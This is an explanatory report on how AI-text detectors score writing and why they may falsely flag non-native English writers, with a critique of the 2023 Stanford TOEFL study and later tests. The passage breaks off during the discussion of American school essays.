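# How reliable AI-text detectors are for non-native English writers, and how their accuracy changes as writers and writing change

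## How AI-text detectors decide and how their errors are counted

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to check student essays, publishers use them to check manuscripts and peer reviews, and some researchers run them on whole archives to estimate how much of the writing in a field now comes from AI. Demand for detectors grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and so did complaints from people whose own writing was flagged as AI-generated. Non-native English writers have had a particular grievance since 2023, when seven detectors tested in a Stanford experiment labelled, on average, most of a sample of exam essays by these writers as AI-generated.

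A percentage like that is hard to interpret without knowing how the detector computes its score, what cutoff its users choose for calling a text AI-written, and which writers were counted as non-native.

All detectors compute a single number (the score) from a text and label the text "AI-generated" if the score is at or above a threshold, as described in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). They differ in how they compute the score. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families: statistics of token probabilities, zero-shot methods that compare language-model likelihoods, and classifiers trained on labelled examples. Other researchers treat the first two as one family, with some reason, since both start from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens. Watermarking,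 where a model's owner plants a hidden statistical signal in its output, is a separate technique because it needs the owner's cooperation.

### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick each token, usually one of the most likely. People don't choose words this way, so human text tends to contain more tokens to which the model assigned a low probability.

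Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built a tool, GLTR, on this difference. For each word, GLTR computes the probability the model gave it, its rank among all the candidates, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spread its probability across the candidates. It then colours words in the model's top 10 green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. In their samples, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. GLTR was designed to help human readers, and the colours raised 35 students' accuracy at telling real passages from generated ones from 54% to 72%. Later benchmarks turned its statistics into an automatic score, which is a harder task than helping readers judge.

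The usual one-number summary of token probabilities is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, given the tokens before it. A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has negative logs of 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens. If the probabilities were instead 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.02, the average negative log would be 2.70 and the perplexity about 15. A detector that relies on perplexity treats the lower value as a sign that a machine wrote the text and the higher value as a sign that a person did.

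This arithmetic also shows the problem for language learners. Replacing the one rare word in the second text, which has probability 0.02, with a more common word of probability 0.2 lowers the perplexity from 15 to about 8.4. Writers with a small English vocabulary make that kind of replacement throughout an essay, so their text can have low perplexity even when they use no AI.

A text's perplexity also depends on which model scores it. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than six million generated texts from 11 language models, alongside 14,971 human documents in eight genres from news to poetry. The human documents had a mean perplexity of 9.1 when scored by LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, and 21.2 when scored by the older GPT-2 XL. Under LLaMA, ChatGPT's texts averaged 3.4 and GPT-4's 5.0, both below the human average. But texts from MPT-30B, an open model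 without chat training, averaged 14.0, so by perplexity alone they would look more human than the human documents.

### Comparing likelihoods

Detectors that use raw perplexity also have to score a text without its prompt, which leads to what Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear in the same sentence. Conversely, a person who continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6" produces text of very low perplexity.

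Zero-shot detectors try to correct for this by comparing how predictable the text is with how predictable it could have been. They use existing language models without training on labelled examples. Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues propose, uses two closely related models. It divides the log-perplexity of the text under one model by the log of the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's next-token predictions are under the other over the same text.

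Suppose two passages both have a log-perplexity of 2.0. One has an odd subject, which makes even the second model's predictions surprising, so its log cross-perplexity is 2.5 and its ratio is 0.8. The other has an ordinary subject and a log cross-perplexity of 2.0, so its ratio is 1.0. Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written when the ratio is below 0.901, so it flags the odd passage and passes the ordinary one, although a plain perplexity test could not tell them apart. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold. In principle, the division should also help a learner who writes plainly, because a plain context lowers the denominator as well as the numerator, but only experiments can show whether it helps enough. The US Constitution scores 0.76, and so is wrongly flagged, because language models have more or less memorised it.

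Fast-DetectGPT, by Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, makes a similar correction with a single text and a set of imagined alternatives. At each position it keeps the preceding words fixed and samples other tokens that a model might have put there, 10,000 of them by default. It works out the average log-probability of these alternatives and their standard deviation, and then locates the actual text on that scale:

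$$d = \frac{\log p(\text{text}) - \text{mean of alternatives}}{\text{standard deviation of alternatives}}$$

*Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to proprietary models, gives the example of a model that might assign probabilities of 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after the word "President". A text that continues with "Joe" scores above the average of the alternatives at that position, while one that continues with a much less likely word scores below it. Bao and colleagues found that, over a whole passage, human texts score near 0 and machine texts near 3. An earlier method, DetectGPT, estimated much the same quantity by rewriting the passage about a hundred times and scoring each rewrite, which took about 340 times as long.

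### Trained classifiers

Developers build a classifier by training a neural network to distinguish texts they know to be human from texts they know to be AI-generated, without explicitly calculating probabilities. Several open detectors start from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model released in 2019. OpenAI trained one version on the output of GPT-2, and another was trained on roughly 27,000 questions with both human and ChatGPT answers.

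Most commercial products now belong to this family. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero, one of the best known, as a deep neural classifier trained end to end on human and AI text. Hans and colleagues, however, list a January 2023 version of GPTZero among the detectors based on perplexity. Tests of GPTZero from early 2023 and from 2026 therefore involve quite different software.

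Vendors rarely explain in detail how they train their detectors, but Emi and Spero (2024) do so for the detector their company sells, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They start with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that the pool contains little AI text. They then have language models write counterparts to a sample of these documents, matching the content closely. After a first round of training, they run the classifier on the wider human pool, add the documents it wrongly flags to the training set along with new AI counterparts, and train again. They avoid using perplexity, partly because it fails on documents that language models have memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence.

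A network trained this way learns whatever features separate the human texts from the AI texts in its training data. If the human texts include few essays by learners, the network may not learn to classify simple, correct, slightly repetitive prose as human, and Park and colleagues warn that it can come to treat features of non-native writing as signs of AI. The bias could also run the other way. Chatbots seldom drop an article or pick the wrong preposition, so a classifier might learn to treat such mistakes as signs of a human writer. We cannot tell from a classifier's design which of these it has learned.

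RAID shows that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the texts it was trained on. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector caught 99.6% of news articles written by GPT-2, the model whose output it was trained on, but 41.5% of those written by GPT-4. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector was trained or tested on and the texts it is now used on.

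### Thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each text a score and labels it "AI-generated" if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that get this label, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that get it. Lowering the threshold increases both rates, so detecting more AI-generated text also means mislabeling more human-written text. A better detector can detect more AI-generated text at the same FPR, but it still has this tradeoff.

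Advertised accuracy doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that an accuracy of 85% means 15% errors but doesn't show which kind. On a test set that is half human and half AI, a detector with 95% accuracy could wrongly flag one human text in ten and miss no AI text, or flag no human text and miss one AI text in ten. An honest student would much prefer the second detector. Another popular summary, the area under the ROC curve, pools performance over all thresholds, including many that no school could use. Hans and colleagues found that it often has no correlation with the detection rate at false positive rates below 1%.

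For this reason, careful studies fix a low false positive rate and report the detection rate at that point. Hans and colleagues use 0.01%, Emi and Spero use 1%, and Dugan and colleagues use 5%. At 5%, a detector would wrongly flag, on average, one essay in a class of twenty students who all wrote their own.

The table shows what happens when users leave the threshold at 0.5, which looks like a natural midpoint, instead of calibrating it. The figures come from Dugan and colleagues. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reprints the false positive rates as a warning against uncalibrated thresholds.

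| Detector | Family | FPR at threshold 0.5 | FPR at threshold 0.95 | Threshold needed for an FPR of about 5%, across eight genres | Detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | Token statistics | 99.3% | 0.05% | 0.73 to 0.86 | 62.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 23.2% | 1.70% | 0.86 to 0.94 | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa-base (GPT-2) | Trained classifier | 6.59% | 3.38% | 0.03 to 0.998 | 59.1% |
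| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.08 to 0.10 | 79.6% |

The false positive rates in the 0.5 column are a poor guide to how well GLTR and Binoculars work. GLTR flags nearly every human text at 0.5 and almost none at 0.95. With its threshold set properly, it catches slightly more AI text than the RoBERTa detector, which had a much lower false positive rate at 0.5. The 0.00% for Binoculars mostly reflects where its scores lie, since its threshold has to come down to about 0.1 before it wrongly flags even 5% of human texts. (RAID seems to have reversed the scale by subtracting the ratio from 1, since 1 − 0.901 is 0.099.) At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars would probably miss most machine text as well. The last column does show that Binoculars is the strongest of the four detectors.

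In the RoBERTa row, the detector needs a threshold of 0.032 on news and 0.998 on poetry to hold false positives at 5%. Someone who calibrated it on news and then screened poems would flag far more than 5% of the human-written poems. Dugan and colleagues conclude that users must calibrate an open classifier on human writing from the domain where they will use it. A change of writers can also push false positives above the intended rate, even if the genre stays the same.

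Commercial products often show verbal labels instead of the threshold, so readers set the threshold without noticing when they decide which labels count as a flag. Emi and Spero, competitors of GPTZero, ran an updated version of it on 91 essays by non-native writers and reported a false positive rate of 7.7%, or 1.1% if the label "Possible AI Content" does not count as a flag.

### One threshold, two groups

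Suppose a detector gives higher scores to more machine-like text, and the scores of texts written by native writers follow a normal curve. A threshold that flags 1% of these texts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. Suppose also that learners' scores follow a curve of the same shape, but 0.8 standard deviations higher because their prose is more predictable. The same threshold is then only 1.53 standard deviations above the learners' average, so it flags about 6% of their texts.

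This can happen without anyone designing the detector to be biased against learners, and without the two groups looking very different. Their score curves overlap heavily, with about a fifth of native texts scoring higher than the average learner text. The gap widens in the tails, where a threshold has to be set to keep the false positive rate low.

Changing the detector's threshold can make the gap between native writers and learners seem smaller or larger, depending on how the gap is measured. If the detector flags 5% of native texts, it flags about 20% of learner texts, a difference of 15 percentage points and a ratio of four. If the threshold is changed so that it flags only 0.1% of native texts, it flags 1.1% of learner texts. The difference falls to one percentage point, which a vendor could present as almost closing the gap, but the ratio rises to eleven, which a critic could cite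 as evidence of unfairness to learners.

Raising the threshold for everyone protects the learners but lets more AI-generated text through. Bringing the learners' false positive rate down to 1% requires raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations, which takes the native rate below 0.1%. If the scores of AI-generated texts follow another curve of the same shape, placed so that the original threshold caught 90% of them, the new one catches about 69%. Real scores are messier, since trained classifiers tend to push most texts towards one end of the scale or the other, but whoever sets the threshold faces the same trade-off.

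The later calculations use an example with round, invented numbers, which no study measured and which describe no actual product. The false positive rate is 1% for native writers and 6% for non-native writers. In both groups, the detection rate is 90% and 10% of texts are AI-generated. Of 1,000 texts from each group, 900 are human-written, and the detector wrongly flags 9 of those by native writers and 54 of those by non-native writers. It also flags 90 of the 100 AI-generated texts in each group. How strongly a flag counts as evidence against a particular writer depends on its positive predictive value, the share of flagged texts that really are AI-generated.

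### Who counts as non-native, and what counts as AI-generated

Calculating either error rate requires knowing which texts are AI-generated, but Geng and Poibeau show that researchers have not settled what that term covers. Some definitions include any text that a machine has modified or extended, while others include only text that a model generated. If a doctoral student drafts a paper in her own English, has a chatbot correct the grammar, and a detector then flags the paper, the flag is correct under the broad definition and a false positive under the narrow one. Non-native writers have more to gain from such help than most, so the choice of definition affects them more.

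"Non-native" also has no settled definition. The simplest criterion is first language, but it puts a Dutch professor who has published in English for thirty years in the same group as a beginner, and it requires asking people. Studies of published papers usually lack this information and use the country of the author's university instead, which counts a Texan who teaches in Seoul as non-native and a Korean postdoc in Texas as native. American schools classify pupils as English learners partly by a proficiency test and remove the label from those who reach the required level, so the group keeps losing its best writers.

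The CEFR, a European scale of language ability from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery, comes closer to measuring the English on the page, which is probably what affects a detector's result. But using it requires a test result for every writer, and the available collections of writing cover only part of the scale. Li and Wan use ICNALE, a collection of short essays by students in Asia, which records each writer's CEFR level and whether English is their native language, a second language used around them, or a foreign language learned mostly in class. Their 2,569 writers consist of 2,496 learners between A2 and B2 and 73 native speakers, so the sample has no learners at the C levels, where many graduate students and working scientists would belong.

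Test sets labelled "non-native" can contain writing by very different people. Emi and Spero check Pangram for bias against "nonnative" English with essays from the TOEFL (an English exam), essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and essays by undergraduates at Asian universities. Park and colleagues use academic manuscripts that non-native writers sent to a professional editing service. A detector could easily flag a fourteen-year-old's essay as AI-written but not a draft chemistry paper, or the reverse, so different results on these test sets wouldn't contradict each other.

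Crude proxies also tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that the invented false positive rates of 1% for native writers and 6% for non-native writers hold, and that a study sorts authors by country. If a fifth of its "non-native" group are in fact native writers, that group's rate would be 5%. If a tenth of its "native" group are in fact non-native, that group's rate would be 1.5%. The study would then find a little over a threefold difference, when the true difference is sixfold.

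## The 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays

The claim that AI-text detectors are biased against non-native writers comes mainly from one short paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, all at Stanford. They released it as a preprint, then published it in the journal *Patterns* in July 2023, and called it a pilot study. They tested a handful of detectors as they were on one day in March 2023, so the numbers are not a guide to how detectors perform now.

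On that day the team ran two sets of human-written essays through seven detectors: GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI, Sapling, Crossplag, Quill.org's AI Writing Check, and OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector. The non-native set was 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. All dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written any. The comparison set was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14, from a collection that the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012 for an automated essay scoring competition.

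On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones. The journal gives the first figure as 61.3%, and news reports usually do too. The AI Weirdness blog post *Don't use AI detectors for anything important* gives the range across individual detectors, as shown in the paper's bar chart.

| | TOEFL essays | US eighth-grade essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 91 | 88 |
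| Verdicts from seven detectors | 637 | 616 |
| Wrong verdicts | 390 | 32 |
| Average false positive rate | 61.22% | 5.19% |
| Range across single detectors | 48% to 76% | 0% to 12% |

All seven detectors did much worse on the TOEFL essays. *Are GPT detectors fair?*, a tidymodels statistics tutorial that reuses the study's data, calculates the gap between the TOEFL essays and all the texts classified in the data as native writing for five of the detectors. The gap was 46 percentage points for Crossplag, 48 for ZeroGPT, 51 for GPTZero, 55 for OpenAI's detector and 71 for Originality.AI.

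### The 98% figure

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 (97.8%) by at least one. Several outlets misreported the second figure as the rate for a single detector. MultiLingual's *The false promise of generative AI detectors* and DailyAI's *AI detectors discriminate against non-native English speakers, argues study* both say that one tool flagged about 98% of the essays. Even a page from the researchers' own university, Stanford Electrical Engineering's *James Zou, et al, warn on the objectivity of AI detectors* (2023), puts the potential for unfair accusations as high as 97%.

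No single detector in the experiment flagged 97.8% of the essays; the highest rate was 76%. The mistaken belief that one did probably comes from the journal's wording, which Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research* quotes: "at least one detector flagged 97.8% of TOEFL essays". Readers can easily take this to mean that one detector flagged nearly all of them. The preprint states more clearly that 89 essays were each flagged by at least one detector. The 97.8% figure applies to a teacher who pastes an essay into one detector after another and acts on the first flag.

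All seven detectors flagged 18 of the same essays. If each had flagged 61% of the essays independently of the others, all seven would have agreed on only about three, so they must have been responding largely to the same features of the text. The 637 verdicts are therefore much weaker evidence than 637 independent trials would be, and a teacher would have learned rather little from a second detector that agreed with the first.

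### Perplexity and word choice

Liang and colleagues think the common factor is low perplexity, which they measured with GPT-2 XL. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73 (P = 0.0001).

That result is close to circular, because most of the seven detectors ran on GPT-2 and unsurprisingly flagged the text that GPT-2 could predict best. It also compares TOEFL essays only with each other. Perplexity could explain the gap between the two groups only if the TOEFL essays had lower perplexity than the American essays, and the preprint reports no direct test of that.

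The researchers' stronger evidence comes from changing the essays. They asked ChatGPT to enhance the word choices in each TOEFL essay to sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the share of "AI-generated" verdicts fell from 61.22% to 11.77%. The number of essays flagged by all seven detectors fell from 18 to one. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays to reflect non-native usage. Perplexity fell, and the share of "AI-generated" verdicts rose from 5.19% to 56.65%, nearly the rate for the original TOEFL essays.

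These are large effects, but the rewritten essays were partly ChatGPT's work. If AI-edited text counts as AI-generated, the drop from 61% to 12% means that the detectors replaced false positives with false negatives. Liang and colleagues describe the change as mitigating the bias, which is an odd description because it involves people running their own writing through a chatbot so that detectors won't flag it as AI-generated.

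The first manipulation is still a fairly good test of what the detectors respond to, though. A working detector should have rated the essays more likely to be machine-written after ChatGPT revised them, but the detectors rated them less likely. They were therefore responding to something that ChatGPT could remove while adding its own words.

The second manipulation is harder to interpret. The simplified American essays had plainer vocabulary, but they also contained ChatGPT's prose, which the detectors were supposed to catch. Either could have raised the flag rate, and some of the new flags may have been correct. ChatGPT's editing can't fully explain the rise to 57%, since the rate fell when ChatGPT was given the opposite instruction, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the simpler words.

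The experiment lacked a third version of each essay that ChatGPT rewrote without instructions about vocabulary, so we don't know what else changed. A chatbot asked to improve word choice may also correct the grammar or reorder sentences. ChatGPT's imitation of a non-native writer also differs from a real learner's writing, because it may well be simple without the learner's occasional mistakes. Later studies that compare the same document before and after editing better separate the effect of style from that of the writer.

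The perplexity explanation does not quite cover OpenAI's detector, a classifier trained on GPT-2's output. It doesn't calculate perplexity, yet its gap of 55 points was in the middle of the range. It had presumably learned to recognise features that tend to go with low perplexity. If so, replacing a perplexity formula with a network trained on that data would not have been enough to remove the problem.

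### Were the two groups comparable?

Small sample size, the first limitation Liang and colleagues list, matters least for the main result. With 91 TOEFL essays, the sampling error on the 61% is at most about 10 percentage points either way, well below the 56-point gap between the groups. The threshold cannot explain the result either. If the scores had followed the normal curves of the earlier example, rates of 5% and 61% would put the two groups' averages about 1.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.8 in that example. Under the same assumption, a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of the American essays would still have flagged about a third of the TOEFL essays.

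The small samples matter more for the reassuring results on the American essays than for the results on the TOEFL essays. A detector that flags none of 88 essays could easily have a true false positive rate of 3%. The AI Weirdness blogger tested one of the detectors that had flagged none of the American essays on an excerpt from their own book, and it rated the passage moderately likely to be AI-written.

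The bigger problem is that the two groups of writers differed in more than their first language. One group was preparing for or taking an English exam, while the other was made up of children at American schools, writing for different purposes and on different topics. A TOEFL essay typically takes a side on a general question and defends it in a few orderly paragraphs, and ChatGPT tends to write the same way when asked for an essay. Some of the 61% could therefore be due to the genre. The experiment didn't test this, which would have required giving native writers the TOEFL questions and measuring how often detectors flagged their answers.

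Little is known about who wrote the 91 essays. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023) describes them as the work of Chinese students in their TOEFL exams, but the preprint specifies only human-written TOEFL essays from a forum. Such a forum could hold real exam answers, practice essays, or model answers written by a tutor. A model answer full of stock phrases would have low perplexity even if its writer had a large vocabulary. The essays also have no exam scores or CEFR levels, so the results can't show whether weaker writers were at greater risk of being misclassified than stronger ones. Because all the essays came from a Chinese site, the results also can't show how the detectors would have classified essays by writers whose first language was Spanish or Arabic.

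### The change of comparison group

In an earlier version of their preprint, Liang and colleagues apparently compared the TOEFL essays with US college admission essays, which they seem to have later replaced with the eighth-grade essays. In the current version's discussion, they still contrast the TOEFL essays with "college essays, which are presumably authored by native speakers". In the methods, they describe 70 real admission essays, 60 of them from a website's collection of successful essays, but do not explain how they picked the 88 eighth-grade essays.

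The data in tidymodels show that the swap hardly changes the size of the gap. Detectors gave 1,831 verdicts on the native texts there, and 59 were wrong. The figure of 1,831 fits the paper's collections if all seven detectors scored the 88 eighth-graders' essays and the 70 admission essays, and five of them scored 145 abstracts from a Stanford course on language processing. The eighth-graders' essays account for 32 of the wrong verdicts, leaving 27 for the other texts. Even if all 27 were on the admission essays, the false positive rate for those essays would be 5.5%, about the same as for the eighth-graders' essays.

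The choice of comparison essays affects how to interpret the gap. Successful admission essays are a poor match for exam essays because applicants can spend months revising them to sound distinctive, which makes them less predictable. School essays by 13-year-olds lack that polish, yet the detectors still classified about 95% of them as human-written. This rules out the objection that the TOEFL essays seemed mechanical only in comparison with highly polished essays.

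But it also complicates the vocabulary explanation, because eighth-graders do not have large vocabularies either. Perhaps their essays were rarely flagged because children misspell words and wander off the point, which makes text harder to predict. If so, the essays most at risk were plain and careful, and a learner who had worked hard to avoid mistakes could have been more likely to be flagged than one who hadn't.

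The Stanford abstracts apparently count as native writing in the reused data, although a graduate-level computing course at Stanford surely includes many students who grew up speaking another language. At most 27 of the 725 verdicts on those abstracts were wrong, or 3.7%. Nobody recorded the students' first languages, so this doesn't prove anything about non-native writers, but it does suggest that the TOEFL result would not apply to all of them.

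### The check on conference papers

Liang and colleagues also looked for this pattern among more accomplished writers, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference's submission deadline and author response period both fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those by authors based in English-speaking countries (P = 0.035, or 0.033 after adjusting for the papers' review ratings).

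This is weak evidence. The test was one-sided, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give a P-value of about 0.07, above the 0.05 cutoff that most journals use for significance. The methods section also describes all the comparisons as paired tests, which suit an essay before and after rewriting but cannot be used on two separate groups of papers. Presumably the description is imprecise and the team used an ordinary two-sample test here.

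The preprint doesn't report the size of the difference, but the P-value and sample size imply that it was small. If the papers were split roughly evenly between the two groups, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If detector scores shifted by that much, a false positive rate of 1% for one group would become about 1.3% for the other. The equivalent shift for the TOEFL essays was nearly twenty times as large, although it was measured in detector scores and the preprint's difference was measured in perplexity.

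The true difference between native and non-native authors might be somewhat larger, since an author's country is an imprecise proxy for native language. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, raise a similar objection to a later study of medical letters, and it applies at least as strongly in machine learning. Review ratings don't solve this problem because they mainly reflect what reviewers thought of the research, not the English.

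More importantly, the comparison measured only perplexity, not false positive rates, so it cannot show that any detector would have flagged one group's abstracts more often than the other's. At most it makes the proposed mechanism slightly more plausible for academic prose, and it gives a reason to expect a much smaller effect there than among people studying for an English exam.

### From seven detectors to detectors in general

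Liang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and that newer ones might behave differently. In the journal version, however, they conclude that the design of many detectors "inherently discriminates against non-native authors", according to Times Higher Education. "Inherently" is too strong, because the experiment showed a serious flaw in seven products but can't show that the flaw is inherent in the technology.

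In *Looking for ChatGPT again*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2023) called false positives for non-native students an urgent problem, partly because those students may already be under more suspicion than others. But Lumley also thought it quite possible that future versions of the detectors would reduce this particular bias, and that it would be important to verify whether they had.

The products have since changed, and some have disappeared. Quill.org and its partner CommonLit shut down AI Writing Check within months, as The Markup reported in *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). GPTZero now states in *ESL and AI detection* that its version 5.0 flags none of the same 91 essays. The essays have been public since 2023, so any company that wants to do well on them has had time to study them.

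## Later tests on essays by writers of known language background

Four teams have since checked the 2023 TOEFL result with more essays and better records of who wrote them. They disagree about how large the gap between native and non-native writers is, and even about which group detectors flag more often.

Jiang and three colleagues work at ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. In 2024 they reported that detectors they had built for GRE essays were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native writers. The other three teams tested existing detectors that anyone can download. Li and Wan used the ICNALE essays by students in Asia. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) and *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) both used essays from American schools. *BAID*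 is a benchmark that also covers dialect, age and other attributes.

| | Li and Wan | Stowe and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners | 4,992 | 10,664 | 3,996 |
| Essays by others | 146 | 31,079 | 4,000 |
| Detectors | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Threshold | FPR of 5% on human texts | Equal rates of false positives and missed AI texts | Each detector's default |
| Group flagged more often | Native speakers, by the strongest detector | Learners by ten detectors, others by two | Learners, by the strongest detector |

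### A detector trained for one exam

Jiang puts the accuracy of the ETS detectors at close to 100 percent. The team trained them on linguistic features of essays by GRE candidates and by ChatGPT. Hao, one of the co-authors, explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) that exams suit this work because candidates answer fixed prompts in a set time under supervision, and ETS has many genuine answers to compare with the AI ones.

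Neither Jiang's summary nor Hao's gives a false positive rate for each language group, but high overall accuracy limits how unfair a detector can be. Suppose a detector is 99% accurate on a test set that is half human and half AI. Even if all its errors are false positives, it flags only 2% of the human essays. If half the human writers are non-native and every error falls on them, their false positive rate is 4% and the native writers' rate is zero. That would still be unfair, but 4% is far below the 61% in the TOEFL experiment.

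Hao uses the ETS result to argue against banning detectors, comparing a ban to outlawing cars because of accidents. On bias, Hao claims only that carefully developed detectors "do not necessarily" disadvantage non-native writers, and the ETS work supports this. It is good evidence that detection does not inherently discriminate, but a teacher can infer little from it about the particular product they have bought.

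A detector can be fair on the GRE and unfair elsewhere because nearly all the conditions on the GRE favoured it. The training essays presumably included many by non-native candidates, so the classifier could learn that people write plain, orderly answers to these prompts. The cutoff for labelling an essay as AI-written also suited these candidates. Non-native speakers who take the GRE are mostly applying to graduate programmes taught in English, so few of them are beginners. None of these conditions applies to a 14-year-old learner's history homework. Hao also writes that a detector becomes less reliable when conditions differ from those it was trained on, and that second-language writers may face different error rates.

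The AI essays were also easy to detect, since ChatGPT wrote them without human editing. In a later experiment with two public GRE prompts, Hao found that detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 and closely related models were generally poor at recognising essays by GPT-5. A user who lowered the threshold to catch GPT-5 would also flag more human writers, and a gap between native and non-native writers that had been too small to notice could reappear.

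### Native speakers flagged more often than learners

Li and Wan found that a writer's CEFR level affected the accuracy of all ten detectors in their results, although their list of detectors has only nine entries. Language environment, their term for whether English is a writer's native, second or foreign language, affected the accuracy of nine. These effects mostly ran in the opposite direction to those in the TOEFL experiment.

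The 5,138 human essays are about either banning smoking in restaurants or part-time jobs for students. Li and Wan had 12 open language models answer the same two questions while imitating each of the 2,569 writers, including their level of English, which produced 61,656 AI essays. Seven of the ten detectors were least accurate on texts in the native group. Binoculars correctly classified 95.0% of texts in the foreign-language group, 93.7% in the second-language group and 84.4% in the native group. GLTR's figures were 82.3%, 82.1% and 60.0%.

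These gaps look smaller in Li and Wan's regression, where the one for Binoculars falls from about 11 points to 5, but the reduction seems to be an artefact. The same 73 people make up the native category for both proficiency and language environment, so the regression can't separate the effects of the two factors and apparently assigns half of the gap to each.

A bigger difficulty is that Li and Wan define bias as a difference in accuracy over human and AI texts together. Low accuracy in the native group could mean that a detector wrongly flagged many native speakers. It could also mean that it missed many AI essays imitating native speakers, which would harm no native speaker at all. Li and Wan don't report false positive rates by group, but their detailed results allow a reasonable estimate. For any one language model, half the texts in each group are human and half are AI, so

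$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{detection rate})$$

In the native group, Binoculars had the same accuracy, 87.5%, on essays from each of five models. It probably flagged every AI essay from those models, so its only errors were false positives. If so, its false positive rate is twice its error rate. The table applies this to the results for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the five models.

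| Writers | Number | Binoculars accuracy | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 470 | 99.0% | 2% |
| Lower B1 | 914 | 98.1% | 4% |
| Upper B1 | 881 | 97.4% | 5% |
| B2 | 231 | 96.1% | 8% |
| Native speakers | 73 | 87.5% | 25% |

The implied rates average 4.9% when weighted by the number of writers. Li and Wan had set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%, so the assumption is probably roughly correct.

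For GLTR, the same formula limits the share of human essays it could have flagged, however many AI essays it caught. When the AI essays came from one smaller model, its accuracy in the native group was 39.4%, so it must have flagged at least 21% of the native speakers' essays, even if it missed every AI essay. When they came from Qwen2.5-72B, its accuracy in both learner groups was almost 98%, so it can't have flagged more than 5% of the learners' own essays.

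The native speakers wrote only 146 essays, so sampling error could put the 25% off by as much as 10 percentage points either way. That makes the gap very hard to measure accurately, but it doesn't put its direction in doubt. The threshold doesn't explain the direction either. It suited learners, who wrote 97% of the human essays used to set it, but a different threshold would have changed the two rates without making the native speakers' essays look less machine-like than the learners'.

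Among the learners, the implied rate also rises steadily with proficiency. This fits the suggestion that mistakes make a writer less likely to be falsely flagged. An A2 learner makes errors that a language model scores as improbable, while a native speaker answering a simple question about part-time jobs makes very few errors. The TOEFL essays may have come from the proficiency levels most at risk, where writers have become accurate but still use plain, rehearsed English. Nobody has tested this directly, and ICNALE has no learners at the C levels, so it can't show whether the risk keeps rising.

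### English learners in American schools

Stowe and colleagues have the largest sample, 41,743 persuasive essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, with each pupil's gender, race, family income and status as an English learner. They tested 16 detectors, none of them commercial. They set each detector's threshold at the equal error rate, where the share of human texts it wrongly flags equals the share of AI texts it misses, so a weak detector wrongly flags many human texts. The precision and recall in their benchmark imply that Desklib, the best of the 16, flagged about 2% of human essays at its threshold, while Binoculars flagged 12% and Ghostbuster 34%.

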